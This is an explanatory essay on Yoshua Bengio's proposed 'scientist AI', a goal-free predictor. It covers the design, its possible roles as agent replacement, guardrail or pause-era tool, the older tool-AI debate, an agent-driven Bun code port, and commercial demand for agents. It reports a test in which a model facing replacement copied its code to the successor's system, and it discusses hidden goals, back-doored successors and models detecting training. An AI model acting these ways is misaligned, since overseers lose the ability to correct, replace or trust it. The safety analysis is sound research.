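# The strategic role of scientist AI: replacement for agents, safeguard on them, or tool for a pause

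## What scientist AI is and the roles proposed for it

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of AI that would explain data and estimate the probability that statements are true, with no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act over many steps to reach a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the design and its possible uses. Bengio then founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, to build it.

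Bengio's case against agents starts with how companies train them. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, then reward it for results or for answers that people like. Bengio thinks either step can give a system goals that nobody intended, especially self-preservation. *Introducing LawZero* cites tests that showed such behaviour, including one in which a model learned it would be replaced and copied its code into the system where the new version would run. A scientist AI would have to predict such behaviour without reproducing it, which Bengio compares to a psychologist studying a sociopath without acting like one.

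Scientist AI is related to the long-discussed ideas of "oracles" and tool AI, systems that inform people and leave the acting to them. Much of that earlier work was about how to contain a superintelligence that had already been built. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead want to train the system so that it is unlikely to form preferences.

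Even if researchers succeed in building a scientist AI, it is unclear what the world would gain, because an AI that answers questions honestly does not by itself stop anyone from building one that acts. Most of the strategic argument is about this problem, and following it requires a fairly exact idea of what a scientist AI would be.

### Agency and its three parts

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues split agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are, while a language model with internet access has many. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal.

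Goal-directedness is the hardest of these to define. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. An image classifier that learns only to match its data does not, but it would have a preference if one category were given double weight. A language model that has only learned the distribution of human text also has no goals in this sense, but developers usually add some afterwards by training it to follow instructions or by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

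Scientist AI has no limit on its intelligence, but its affordances are restricted to one kind of output, a probability, and it is supposed to have no goal-directedness. The argument for this design is that loss of control to an AI requires all three properties, so removing any one would deal with most of the danger. The design targets both affordances and goal-directedness because agency comes in degrees, and targeting two properties provides a margin of safety.

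Limiting the system's affordances makes it less safe than it might seem to. A health minister or a chip engineer can change the world by acting on a probability it provides, and the authors concede that even a question-answering system can count as an agent that works through its users. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on the claim about goals.

### The predictor

The core of the design is the predictor, which takes a question in context and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. This number is meant to be the probability that the statement is true, whereas the probabilities from an ordinary language model measure how likely a word is to come next in a text.

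The target for that number is the posterior: the probabilities that competing explanations deserve once the data are in. Bayes' rule gives it. The posterior probability of a theory is proportional to the probability the theory had beforehand (its prior, which here favours short theories) multiplied by how well it predicts the data:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

To answer a question, the predictor should then average over the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose one theory of a new drug has posterior 0.9 and implies no harm, while a rival has posterior 0.1 and implies an 80% chance of harm. The probability of harm is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A system that used only the most probable theory would report zero, and anyone relying on that answer could let through an action with an 8% chance of harm.

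No computer can average exactly over all theories, so a neural network approximates the result. A separate component proposes explanations and arguments, and the predictor scores each statement in them. The designers think the proposing component can be unreliable or even self-serving, as long as the scoring stays neutral.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose rewriting training data to record people's statements as claims they made, which they call contextualization. They imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained to continue text would come to repeat it. Scientist AI would instead be trained on records of the form "this person wrote, on this date, that the Earth is flat", which are true whatever shape the Earth has. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proven results would go in as facts. Whether the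 Earth is flat would remain an unobserved variable, which the predictor has to infer from everything else. From the posts, it should learn that some people hold this belief.

Attribution alone is not enough, though. Suppose each post were twice as likely to appear on a flat Earth as on a round one, and the predictor treated the posts as independent evidence. Twenty posts would then multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 2²⁰, about a million. The predictor avoids this error only if it finds the common cause behind the posts, such as a subculture or a running joke, after which the twentieth post adds almost no evidence. So the protection depends on a good model of why people write what they write. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that such unifying explanations will prevail, and they say this assumption still needs empirical testing. They specify requirements for contextualization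 but no finished algorithm.

### Why its makers expect no hidden goals

An accurate predictor could still have an agenda. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who, when asked to forecast his own World Cup match, can be right by predicting a loss and then throwing the game. The designers' answer is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards or penalises the predictor for anything that happens after it gives an answer. The network starts from random settings, which are very unlikely to contain coherent goals, and training then pushes it only towards a better fit with a fixed set of data. It has no memory from one question to the next, so it can't carry a plan across them. Users can also ask for the probability of an event assuming nobody ever sees the answer, which removes the predictor's opportunity to make its own forecast come true. A theory of the world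 with a schemer hidden inside it also needs a longer description, which makes it less probable from the start. Bengio and colleagues estimate in the 2025 paper that ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024.

The 2026 paper turns this into a bound. Call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a filter that withholds risky ones, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to how well they meet the training objective. Then, at any point in training,

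P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the random start, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues say the result depends on four conditions. Training must not enrich the dangerous predictors by more than a bounded factor. Those predictors must be rare at every level of accuracy to begin with. The training process must be consequence-invariant. Whoever sets the prior and gathers the data must do so without building in a slant towards some outcome. Bengio and colleagues add a separate condition, that even a perfect posterior with its filter must be safe over a whole deployment as well as answer by answer. Somebody must check or assume this for each case.

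If the condition on enrichment holds, the theorem follows in a few lines of algebra. The important question is whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either one directly. Researchers could refute the claim that they are small by finding many dangerous predictors in a band, but failing to find them would not prove it. The paper illustrates the scale with a mental-health chatbot whose filter must wrongly approve 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the whole pattern has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper warns that this number is only illustrative, and the warning is important because a hidden goal would be a single cause of all ten thousand errors, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would tell us nothing. The remaining support is a decent argument, though not a measurement, that training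 gives no push towards such a goal.

The result also has a narrow scope. It does not cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, interactions among several predictors, or agents that someone builds around the predictor by repeatedly asking it which action would reach a goal. These omissions matter a lot for strategy, since most of them concern what people do with the system after it leaves the laboratory.

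### Four roles

The 2025 paper lists three uses.

Scientist AI could be a tool for human scientists. It would hold several theories of, say, a disease, and suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would run the experiments, add the results to the data, and repeat the process. Medicine is the benefit its proponents mention most readily. In its strongest form, the proposal is that scientist AI could replace agents, because if good answers are enough to produce cures and new materials, much of the reason for building agents disappears.

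Scientist AI could also serve as a separate guardrail on an agent built by someone else. It would estimate the harm of each action the agent proposes and block any action above a set threshold. The authors offer this role in case the world builds agents against their advice. If a safety rule is vague, scientist AI would consider the rule's plausible readings and estimate the chance that the action breaks at least one of them. LawZero has promoted this role prominently, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) quotes its research director, Iulian Serban, calling scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on safeguards for whole AI systems, describes a more modest role for it, as one supervisory layer among independent controls. In that arrangement, an outside program might propose installing a software patch, and scientist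 AI would forecast the patch's likely effects.

The last use on the list is as a research tool for building safer and smarter AI. Bengio and colleagues would ask it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. They argue that an agent with its own aims would be harder to trust with this work, because it could slip a back door into its successor that no human reviewer would spot. They want to know how to build a safe superintelligent agent because they think humanity might need one to defend itself against a rogue one, which treaties and regulation cannot rule out. So the proposal does not necessarily end in a world without agents, and Bengio's launch post likewise names the design of safe agents as a later aim.

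The policy debate adds a fourth role for scientist AI, as a lawful source of benefits during a pause, a period in which law or agreement restricts the development of more capable agents. A pause deprives the public of whatever the restricted systems would have delivered. If scientist AI could deliver a good part of that and stay legal, the pause would be easier to accept and perhaps easier to maintain. The 2025 paper does not list this among its uses, but it contains a starting point for the idea. It describes the race between companies and between countries as a game that only global coordination can solve, and it expresses the hope, in one sentence, that coordination will become easier once there is a safer way to get the benefits. It gives no argument about which governments would agree to what.

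These roles are in tension. Using scientist AI as a guardrail makes agents safer to sell, while permitting it as an exception makes sense only if the law restricts agents. A government that relied on the guardrail might well conclude that it doesn't need a pause.

### What exists so far

Nobody has built a scientist AI at the scale of the leading commercial models. In autumn 2026, LawZero's research page listed theory papers and one modest experiment, but no trained scientist AI of any size. Fornasiere and colleagues write that work on building one is under way, including tests of each component at increasing scales.

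The experiment used existing open language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking part of the activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish blanking from noise. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could detect from its own internal activity whether it is in training. This finding supports the worry that motivates scientist AI, but it gives no evidence that scientist AI works.

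In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA would donate computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. As a short-term fallback that doesn't require the full design, the 2025 paper proposes fine-tuning an existing frontier model to act as a guardrail. Because that model would have learned by imitating people, the guardrail would lack the property that distinguishes scientist AI.

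### Four links

Scientist AI must meet four conditions to succeed in any of these roles. It must be honest and accurate enough for the job. It must be ready before the agents it is supposed to replace, check or make unnecessary have done their damage. People must use it. And its use must extend to all the actors who matter, because a guardrail on some companies' agents does not constrain the agents of a company that goes without one.

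As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the probability that scientist AI works is 0.6, that it comes in time is 0.5, that people use it is 0.5, and that its use covers the right actors is 0.4, with each probability conditional on the earlier ones. None of these numbers is especially pessimistic, but the probability that all four conditions hold is only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%.

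The estimates need to be conditional because the links are not independent, and multiplying separate estimates can give a badly wrong result. Delay, for example, affects more than one link, because a system that arrives late enters an economy already organised around agents, which makes adoption harder as well. Delay also matters for the guardrail, which the 2025 paper requires to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so whether it works depends on how capable the agents have become by the time it is ready.

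The last three links all depend on politics, which can raise the overall chance of success. For example, there might be an even chance that the major governments take the danger seriously. If they do, the last three links might have probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, since the same governments would supply money, rules and treaties. If they don't, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the chance that the system works is 0.6 in both cases. The overall chance of success is then about 24% in the first case and 0.4% in the second. The average of the two is about 12%, which is double the figure from multiplying the averages and comes almost entirely from the case where governments act.

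## Whether a system that only answers questions can do the work of agents

The claim that scientist AI could replace agents rests on three premises: most of what society wants from AI is knowledge, such as which compound will treat a disease; producing knowledge does not require a system that pursues goals; and people can take the actions themselves, quickly and cheaply enough that they lose little by going without agents.

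Bengio and colleagues mostly defend the premise about goals. They argue in the 2025 paper that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency. Their best-known example is protein structure prediction, where models have advanced biology by answering one kind of question. They support the premise about demand mainly by naming fields that matter to the public, such as healthcare, and they largely assume that people will be available to act. They also concede that many human tasks require agency, so the claim cannot cover everything companies want agents for. How much it covers depends mostly on the people who would act on the system's answers.

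### Research without an agent

Scientific research is the best case for replacing agents. Bengio and colleagues propose a cycle of theories and experiments in which people take all the actions and the system prioritizes the experiments that should most reduce uncertainty about the theories.

Suppose doctors consider two theories of a disease equally likely. One is that a virus causes it, and the other is that the patient's own immune system does. The doctors can run only one experiment. They could give a patient an antiviral drug. The patient would then have a 60% chance of improving if the virus theory is true and a 40% chance if the immune theory is, since some patients recover anyway. Or they could test the patient's tissue for the virus, which they would have a 90% chance of finding if the virus theory is true and a 10% chance if the immune theory is.

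The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which has the bit as its unit. For two theories with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy H is 1 bit when the two theories are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards. After the drug trial, Bayes' rule gives the favoured theory a probability of 0.6 whatever the result. H(0.6) is 0.97, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits. After the tissue test, the favoured theory has a probability of 0.9. H(0.9) is 0.47, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits, about eighteen times as much as from the drug trial.

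The more informative experiment is the one whose outcome the theories disagree about more. The doctors couldn't choose by asking which outcome is harder to predict, because both are fifty-fifty beforehand. One positive tissue test gives the virus theory odds of nine to one. Each patient in the drug trial shifts the odds only by a factor of 1.5, so improvements would have to outnumber failures by six to provide evidence as strong.

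No computer can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator that samples informative experiments more often than uninformative ones. Its training data would come from simulation. The system would pick a candidate experiment, pick a theory in proportion to its probability, and simulate the result the theory predicts. None of this requires acting on the world. But the generator still optimises for information, and Bengio and colleagues see a danger in that, because tampering with a source of information can look like a way to gain it. They would exclude such experiments and have scientist AI check the remaining proposals for harm.

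They add that most investigations stay within one field, so narrow models limited to that field might be enough for now. If a problem needs a more general system, they suggest using that system to train a narrow one.

### The tool AI debate

People debated this question long before anyone proposed scientist AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped run, would not recommend donating to the institute, which worked on making future AI safe. One of his objections was that the institute had ignored tool AI.

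Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He said that a tool and an agent both start by calculating from the data which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then displays a summary of the calculation, whereas the agent executes the action. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can leave out the execution. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because practically all software could already run that way.

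He had also heard the objection that a tool needs to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that a tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more data would help, explain what to collect and why. The research cycle that Bengio and colleagues published thirteen years later develops this answer in detail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year. He pointed out that most software does not advise anyone. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car applies stability control without waiting for the driver's approval. People notice the few programs that require their input, but in most programs human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

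Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying a plan is as simple as it sounds. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, no human can verify unaided that the protein will fold as the AI predicts. Requiring plans that people can understand creates a new problem, because a system that selects explanations by their effect on the reader may choose misleading ones.

Scientist AI's training never rewards the predictor for what readers do with an answer, which is a reason to worry less about misleading explanations. But proposals are still difficult to verify. A person who cannot check a proposal can only trust it, so their approval adds delay but not much safety.

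The most thorough critique of tool AI is Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It makes two claims that people often conflate. The first is that agents are more useful, because advice is only a substitute for the results people want. The second is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns better when it can choose what to compute and which data to seek.

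In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expected very capable AI to develop as a collection of services, each performing a task such as translation. He counted agents as one kind of service but argued that such AI need not be a single agent. He thought these services together could eventually automate AI research itself without any one agent pursuing a broad goal. He also argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that oversight need not slow basic research, because people can guide and monitor the research without taking part in every step.

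Drexler's account implies that society could get most of the benefits of AI without a general agent, which supports part of the replacement claim. But it does not show that a system that only answers questions would be enough, because many of the AI services he describes take actions.

### Usefulness and intelligence

Gwern's claim about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only one of its steps gets faster. If a person accounts for half the time it takes to make each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. More generally, if people take up a share h of the time, faster machines can multiply the speed by at most 1/h. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for a growing share of the delay.

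People can also become the main source of error. Gwern gives the example of chess played by humans with computer help. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

A materials test illustrates the claim about intelligence. Engineers want to find the temperature above which a material fails, to within 1% of the possible range. If they test at random temperatures, they will need on the order of a hundred tests. If they choose each test to halve the remaining range, seven are enough, because 2⁷ is 128. Gwern gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

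Gwern also offers a short proof that the best possible agent performs at least as well as the best possible tool. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it can do better when actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when actions help. It also compares the two on performance alone, so it doesn't show that the extra performance is worth the risk.

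The larger problem is that Gwern uses a very broad notion of agency. It includes attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight some parts of a text more than others, and a predictor can use attention as well as any agent can. Halving a temperature range also doesn't require caring what happens to the material. The experiment generator in the research cycle chooses data the way Gwern recommends, so Bengio and colleagues can accept much of the claim about intelligence while denying that intelligence requires goals in the world.

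Systems that only answer questions would have more trouble replacing trial and error. A robot arm learns to grip by trying, adjusting and trying again, and Gwern points out that a set of random arm movements might not contain a single successful grip to learn from. A predictor could study records of other systems' attempts, but those records would not focus on the predictor's own weak points unless somebody carried out the attempts it proposed.

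Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. Gwern notes how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict a fixed body of text. This suggests that a system can acquire a lot of ability without choosing its data, but also that a model trained only to predict can learn to imitate an agent fairly well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger argument that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. That argument applies best to training that rewards results, which the scientist AI design avoids. It would apply more strongly to scientist AI if the designers found that they needed such training to make the predictor good enough.

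The post *Tools want to become agents* also raises a problem with asking a tool for plans. The best plan makes the best use of the available resources, and the AI is one of them. A company that asks for the most efficient plan might therefore get the honest answer that it should put the AI in charge.

### A port of half a million lines

A recent software project illustrates these arguments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using agents in May to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Rust would rule out many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes, but he estimated that translating the code by hand would take three engineers about a year. With agents it took eleven days and cost about $165,000 at list prices.

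Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the Claude model he used, so he is not a neutral source. But some outside evidence suggests that the new version works well enough to use. Willison (2026), a programmer, searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which indicates that it runs on the new version.

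Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two more looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The whole project used roughly 50 workflows, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. Minutes into the first full run, agents were interfering with each other's files, and he had to forbid the commands responsible.

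According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents took about two days to write a first draft, which did not run, and another twelve hours to fix about 1,600 compiler errors. They then worked through Bun's tests, reducing the number of test files with failures from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on every platform. He has since counted 19 regressions (things that used to work and stopped working) and says the team has fixed all of them.

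A predictor could have done much of this work. The reviewing agents saw only the proposed change and had to find what was wrong with it, and a predictor could answer that question. It could also answer whether a translated file behaves like the original. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. In one case, a line was inside a check meant only for testing, so Rust left it out of the released program. An accurate predictor might well have given that line a high probability of error. Even for the first draft, a separate component could have proposed a translation of each file and the predictor could have scored it.

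The rest of the work was making a change, running the program, reading the error and trying again. The agents saved 6,502 changes, not counting merges, or about one every two and a half minutes, day and night. If a person had to enter each change, run the tests and return the result to the predictor, it would take about 540 hours at five minutes a change, or three months of full-time work, and about 1,600 hours at fifteen minutes a change. Both figures are probably too low, because many changes went through several rounds before an agent saved them.

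Even so, they compare well with the roughly 5,400 hours in three engineer-years. Ten people could finish the five-minute version in a week and a half if they could work in parallel. So having people relay a predictor's answers would be far better than having no AI, which counts in favor of the replacement claim.

Someone who relays a change every five minutes has not checked it. The new version added about a million lines, and reading them at 500 lines an hour would take 2,000 hours, more than a working year. People in the loop couldn't both keep up with the AI and examine what it wrote. If they only relay changes, a simple script could replace them. But as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a script that feeds the predictor's answers and the new results back into the predictor turns it into an agent.

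Sumner instead kept control by reading the agents' output for recurring mistakes and changing their instructions when he found one, rather than correcting the code by hand. He also compared many files with the originals, confirmed that the tests were really running, and decided when to merge. This is much closer to Drexler's guidance from outside the loop than to a person approving each step.

The port strongly supports Gwern's claim that agents are more useful because they act, but it is much weaker evidence for the claim that they are more intelligent. The agents did better as they worked because they got information from compiler errors and failed tests, and a predictor could have used the same information if a person had passed it on. The port also doesn't show whether a system trained only to predict would understand code as well as Claude does.

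The task also suited agents unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and Bun's tests, which worked whatever language the program was written in, made more than a million checks on each of the main platforms. Most work has no such specification or tests. When no test can settle whether a result is good, somebody has to judge it, and honest probabilities become more valuable.

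### Where replacement is plausible

Other kinds of work can be sorted by how long each cycle takes, including the time for the AI to answer, a person to act on the answer, and the world to respond. Suppose that in programming the AI and the compiler take a minute each and the person takes five. Removing the person makes the cycle three and a half times as fast. Now suppose a biologist spends two days setting up an experiment in which cells grow for sixty days. Removing the biologist saves only about 3% of the time, so making the AI an agent would hardly speed up the research.

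Replacement is therefore plausible where actions take a long time to show results, or where decisions are few and important. Much medical research fits this description, as do diagnosis, forecasting, policy analysis and engineering design up to the point of construction. So does reviewing contracts, proofs or other people's code, where the answer is all that is needed. Experimental science could leave this group if robots begin to run experiments in hours, because the person approving each experiment would then be the slowest part of the process.

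A system that only answers questions cannot plausibly replace agents in long computer tasks where each step depends on the result of the last, or in driving, controlling robots and stopping a cyberattack in progress. It also cannot replace them when people use an agent so that nobody has to pay attention. For example, a small business that wants an AI to deal with customers overnight gains little from excellent advice on what to tell them.

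Software is the hardest case for the claim that a predictor can replace agents, because AI companies do much of their own research by writing and running code. A company could use a predictor to review that code and still have a strong reason to let agents write it.

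## Commercial demand for agents and for answers

Buyers might prefer an agent even where a predictor could do the same work. Bengio seems to expect this. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the world is "demanding and building" agents with goals.

Demand for agents looks stronger when measured by revenue growth than by number of users. Far more people ask AI questions than hand whole jobs to an agent. But most of the people asking questions pay nothing, and much of the recent growth in revenue comes from businesses that use agents to write software.

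### What people ask of ChatGPT

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is probably the most widely used AI product. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 700 million weekly users in July 2025. The team, which included economists from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. A message counted as "asking" if the user wanted information or advice, "doing" if they wanted a piece of work such as a redrafted email or a computer program, and "expressing" if they wanted neither.

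Over the whole sample, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking and doing had equal shares in July 2024, but a year later asking had 52% and doing 35%. Consumers were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by then, so roughly 1.3 billion of those were asking.

People use ChatGPT differently at work, where 56% of messages were requests to perform a task and 35% were requests for information or advice. Among people in computer-related jobs, requests for information or advice made up 47% of work messages, compared with 32% among people in non-professional jobs. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is probably most valuable for supporting decisions, especially in jobs that depend on knowledge.

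The pattern has lasted. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers over a billion users, asking is still the largest category outside work, and people are more than twice as likely to request a piece of work on the job as off it. But these figures leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent, which began as a coding tool and now does other office work. The omission probably understates business and technical use, as *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges, and it may also exaggerate the growth of asking. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools and agents outside ChatGPT.

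The split between asking and doing also differs from the split between predictors and agents. "How do I create a budget?" counts as asking, but no single probability answers it. Rewriting an email counts as doing but doesn't need an agent, because the user can read the result and decide whether to send it. So a product that could write but not act would compete for most of what people do with ChatGPT, while a predictor alone would compete for only some of the questions.

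### What businesses hand to agents

Agents have far fewer users than chatbots. OpenAI reported 3 million weekly users of its agent Codex earlier in 2026, well under 1% of ChatGPT's total. But they use it heavily. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex produced 64% of the text, measured in tokens (word fragments), that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June 2026.

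Agents can account for a larger share of tokens than of requests. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) points out that agents produce more text because they carry out longer tasks. If an agent's task took 20 times as many tokens as a chat reply, Codex could produce 64% of the tokens while handling only about 8% of the requests. Buteau reports, in a blog summary of OpenAI's research on Codex, that about 17% of organizational users were active on Codex.

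People are giving agents longer tasks, and more of the users are not programmers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long each request would have taken a person. By those estimates, about a quarter of the individual users in the sample had, by May 2026, given Codex at least one task that would have taken a person more than eight hours. Among business customers, the number of weekly users in legal roles grew 108-fold from February, compared with fivefold among engineers. OpenAI doesn't give the starting numbers, so the legal figure could reflect growth from a very small base. Coding and operating computer systems still account for nearly three quarters of the messages people send to agents. The Next Web (2026) notes that all the statistics in the paper come from OpenAI, which profits from selling Codex.

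### Where the revenue comes from

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the gap between them is uncertain.

Businesses supplied just over 40% of OpenAI's revenue earlier in the year. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that they overtook consumers in the third quarter, once the company's new tools for coding with agents caught on. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had hardly been "in the conversation" on coding in the first half of the year.

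Anthropic depends even more on businesses. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as nearly $4.6 billion, of which about $3.8 billion came from customers who pay by use and $789 million from subscriptions. The pay-by-use revenue may also include payments for answers, since a company that uses Claude to answer customers' questions on its website can pay the same way as one that uses agents. But charging by use makes agents lucrative, because a long task uses many more tokens than a short answer. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

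The best evidence on agents alone is from 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) reports that Claude Code's annualized revenue was $200 million in July of that year. By December it had passed $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025). The December figure equals a little over a fifth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but probably a smaller share of the company's annualized revenue that month, since its sales were growing so fast. It also leaves out what Anthropic earns from other companies' coding products that run on its models, such as Cursor, so coding agents as a whole brought in more than Claude Code did, though nobody outside the company can say how much more.

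Consumers use AI heavily but pay little for it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts ChatGPT's paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5% of weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. If consumers supplied less than half of OpenAI's $10 billion in quarterly revenue, the average user brought in at most about $4 that quarter.

A system that only answers questions could still do a lot of good without earning much, which is a reason not to judge its value to society by its likely sales. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 generative AI gave Americans at least $97 billion of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

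### More code, but not much more software

A company that pays by use pays for an agent's activity, whether or not it leads to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far activity and finished products can diverge. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on AI tool use, covering more than 100,000 developers.

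Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. Developers might also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To reduce this problem, they matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and tried the same method on coding tools that don't use AI.

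Developers who used AI to complete lines of code saved about 40% more changes. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of packaged versions released for users rose by only 30%. The researchers also found that new apps had become more common overall across four software marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four.

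Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. Their model combines AI output X with human effort H at each stage of production. With equal weights, which are chosen here only for illustration, the output of one stage is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If X and H both start at 1, doubling the AI's output raises Y by 21%, and even unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%. If people could then review twice as much, Y would double.

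Under the model, scientist AI could be most valuable where agents already produce more than people can check. If its probabilities helped people review code twice as fast, they would get more from their agents than by running additional ones. But agents can review code too, as they did in the Bun port, so a predictor would have to be noticeably more reliable than they are to be worth buying.

The study is weaker evidence that businesses get poor value from agents. It mostly covers public code and leaves out software that companies sell to other businesses or use internally, where agents may be most useful. Businesses are also spending more, even though releases have risen only modestly.

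### Buyers who need a probability

The most likely customers for a predictor are people who must make a decision themselves and would pay for a well-calibrated probability. A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about one in ten of the statements it rates at 10% should be true.

Suppose, for example, that a biopsy does one unit of harm to every patient and prevents 50 units of harm in a patient who has the disease. A doctor should order it whenever the probability of disease is above 1/50, or 2%. The doctor needs an accurate probability and would gain little from an agent that could also book the biopsy. If a system reports 1% for patients whose real risk is 4%, the doctor will skip biopsies they need.

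Lawyers need probabilities to decide whether to settle. A client with a 60% chance of winning $1 million, who would have to spend another $100,000 on the trial, should accept any offer above $500,000 if only the money matters. Insurers sell contracts whose price depends on the probability of a claim. For a $1 million claim, raising the risk from 2% to 3% adds $10,000 to the expected payout.

Bengio adds that the predictor would estimate how reliable its answers are and could decline to give unreliable ones. That would be useful to a professional who is responsible for the result.

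Professionals who need good probabilities may also want agents for the rest of their work. Among the business functions for which OpenAI reports growth in Codex users, the number of users grew fastest in legal work. A law firm might want both a calibrated estimate of its chance of winning a case and an agent to search ten thousand documents, and it would probably spend more time on the documents.

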